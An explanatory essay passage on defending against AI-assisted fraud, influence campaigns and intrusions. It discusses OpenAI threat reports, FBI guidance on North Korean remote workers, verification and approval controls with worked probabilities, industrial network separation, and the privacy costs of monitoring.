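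Companies share information more easily when they are the victims. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced plans to use the Forum to exchange information about Chinese-linked theft of their technology, according to a policy brief from the think tank FDD, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). An AI developer has less to gain from sharing when the victim is a water utility or another organization's payroll department.

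### When one supplier refuses

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report that clearly described the same campaign. OpenAI found that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

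The refusal therefore didn't break the chain, because the group could do the planning another way. The group ran into trouble later, when it needed an audience. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views. But OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign, and the posts might have drawn little attention even without the removals, so we can't attribute the small audience entirely to the platforms.

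A second case also points to the audience as the difficult link. A user connected to a Russian network generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts. One tweet got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, and another got 57 views from an account with 827. The AI had written both, so OpenAI thought follower counts were the more likely explanation for the difference. Removing the one popular account would have done more than blocking the prompt.

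These were propaganda campaigns, which differ from an attack on a plant because they need an audience rather than access. But the Takaichi case is an unusually clear example of a developer blocking its own link without stopping the operation.

Banning a user also cuts off a source of information for investigators. The same Chinese user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models. OpenAI learned this only because the user kept coming back to have reports edited. The developer of a model that people run on their own computers doesn't have this source of information at all.

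### Checking who someone is

The FBI told companies in October 2026 that no single sign reliably identifies a North Korean remote worker. Honest remote workers do many of the same things. The FBI recommends "identity in depth", which means layering checks and access limits from the job application to the end of employment, and paying attention when several weak signs appear together.

Requiring several signs before flagging an applicant reduces false alarms. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 applicants are impostors, and one sign appears in 80% of impostors and 5% of honest applicants. If the company flags everyone with that sign, it flags eight impostors and about 500 honest people, so fewer than 2% of those flagged are impostors. If it requires three such signs, and they are independent, it flags about five impostors and one honest person.

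The company has then missed half the impostors, which is why the FBI treats coinciding signs as a reason to investigate further, not as proof. The signs may also coincide for innocent reasons. For example, somebody who has just moved may have a new address, a new bank account and an unfamiliar internet connection.

The signs are usually spread across departments. Human resources has the documents, IT has the logins, and payroll may notice that a worker keeps changing bank accounts. A manager may notice that the person on the call doesn't seem to know the work. A single company can therefore have the same visibility problem as the whole chain. The FBI says these departments detect more when they combine what they know.

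The FBI says that asking for a passport, several forms of identification or a live check makes the fraud harder, but it gives no figures for how many impostors any of these measures stops. It attributes the workers' growing use of hired helpers partly to better detection. This is indirect evidence that the checks hinder the workers, but also evidence that the workers have found a way to continue at greater expense.

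Besides the wasted salary, employers almost always lose data, the FBI says, because most of these workers have to record their screens for their supervisors. Giving a new remote employee access only to what the job requires limits that loss even when every identity check has failed.

### Checking what someone asks for

An organisation can also check the request rather than the person's identity. It can confirm an instruction through a second channel that the sender didn't choose, for example by calling a colleague on the number in the company directory. Or it can require two-person approval, so that nobody can make a large payment or change a dangerous setting alone.

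Neither control requires anyone to recognise a deepfake, which matters because the face on a video call may be real. The FBI says the North Korean hackers who impersonate people on these calls have begun making deepfakes but still overwhelmingly use genuine recordings of earlier victims. It expects the same precautions to help against both.

The evidence for these two controls is weaker than their popularity suggests. At Arup, a check with headquarters exposed the fraud, but only after the money had gone. None of the deception experiments included a second approver, and they ended when someone clicked a link, gave away information or installed an app.

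A second approver adds less protection when the same trick works on both people. Suppose a fake voice gets a payment past a single approver 30% of the time. If the two approvers' judgements were independent, it would get past both 9% of the time. But suppose the voice is good enough to convince anybody in 20% of attempts, and in the rest it convinces each approver independently 12.5% of the time. It would still get past a single approver 30% of the time, but it would get past both about 21% of the time.

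Now suppose the second person ignores the voice and calls back on a directory number, and that this check fails 5% of the time whatever the voice sounds like. The fake then gets past both people only 1.5% of the time. Two different kinds of check protect far better than two people making the same check. In the video-call thefts, the invitation often came from a colleague's real account and the video showed the colleague's real face, so recognising the account and the face gave the target little extra protection.

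AI can help with this checking. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. That is encouraging, but the ratio doesn't measure harm, because a scammer's request may produce a message for hundreds of people, while an employee who asks about a message protects only themselves.

### Separating the office from the machinery

Industrial companies can accept that deception will sometimes succeed and prevent a compromised office account from giving an intruder control of equipment such as pumps. Dragos recommends separating the office and control networks, securing remote access and using strong authentication, so that an intruder can't easily move between them. It also recommends monitoring traffic inside the control network in case those barriers fail.

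The login at Monterrey withstood the attack, which is evidence for strong authentication, but this is only one case. Dragos doesn't compare utilities with and without these controls, so its account doesn't show how much each control reduces the risk.

Separating the control network from the office network protects against intruders who come through the office network, but not against code that somebody carries in, as reportedly happened at Natanz. Monitoring inside the control network may detect an unfamiliar device or an odd command, even if an insider is responsible.

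Dragos warns that AI leaves defenders less time between the first break-in and an attempt on industrial equipment. If a utility reviews its office network's alarms once a week and an intruder needs ten days to find a way towards the controls, at least one review will happen before the intruder finds it. If AI cuts the ten days to one, the chance of a review that day is only one in seven. The utility would have to review the same alarms every day to get the same protection, and a small utility may have no one to do that.

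### One strong link, or several?

The argument for a few strong controls is that an attacker has to get through every link on the route, and some controls hold however convincing the deception is. Coinbase's bribed support staff could not hand over customers' funds because their work accounts didn't allow it, and a better language model would not have changed that.

But that control didn't protect the customers, whom the criminals deceived directly. Attackers choose among routes, so a defender who secures one link almost perfectly may mostly divert them to another.

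This favours controls at points that many routes share. Suppose an attacker can try three separate ways in, each with a 20% chance of success, and all three lead to the same last link, which works 20% of the time. The chance of a successful attack is about 9.8%. Closing one entrance lowers it to 7.2%, while halving the chance of success at the last link lowers it to 4.9%.

At an industrial site, the point that different attack chains share is often the equipment. Safety systems, manual operation and stored water limit the damage from a stopped pump whether the intruder used a stolen password, a bribe or an exposed controller. These measures don't protect against data theft, so a company mainly worried about espionage would defend a different shared point, for example by limiting who can copy files.

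If defenders rely on the shared point alone, its failure exposes every route at once. For example, if the final approver at a company decides by recognising the director's voice, one good imitation may defeat the control meant to back up all the others. Adding a second control of a different kind is more useful there than improving the first. Physical controls have an advantage because an imitated voice can't directly open a locked cabinet or a mechanical valve, although it might fool the person with the key.

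### What the checks cost

Every check takes up the time of people who have done nothing wrong. If confirming a payment takes 15 minutes and a company makes 2,000 payments a week, confirming them all would take 500 hours a week, or the work of about 12 full-time employees. Confirming the 20 largest takes five hours. Companies therefore have to set a threshold, and smaller payments go through with less protection. In a control room, delay can itself be dangerous. If a tank is overflowing, an operator needs some way to act without waiting for a second approval, and the company then has to guard against misuse of that exception.

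Identity checks can hurt honest workers. The FBI says aggressive controls against North Korean workers carry "unusually high risks" of false positives, which can harm legitimate employees and filter out qualified applicants. It advises against relying on lists of banned names, partly because some of the names belong to people whose identities North Korean workers stole. If employers shared such lists, a victim of identity theft could be rejected by all of them. A company can reduce this risk by having a person review each case and letting the applicant respond.

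Checking for impostors throughout employment means monitoring every employee's logins, locations and downloads, which also reveal when they work and where they live. Staff who resent this monitoring may become less willing to report a strange phone call, and security teams depend on those reports.

AI developers face the same problem with their users, on a much larger scale. OpenAI can examine what people type, which is how it could report that a scam worker in Cambodia asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. That access also covers medical and legal questions from many people with no connection to crime. Looking for patterns across accounts catches more than judging single requests, but it requires the company to analyse more of those conversations. Sharing whole conversations with banks or employers might occasionally reveal a complete chain, but it would mostly expose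 innocent users. Sharing only an email or web address after an investigation reveals much less about other users, though it also reveals less about the chain.
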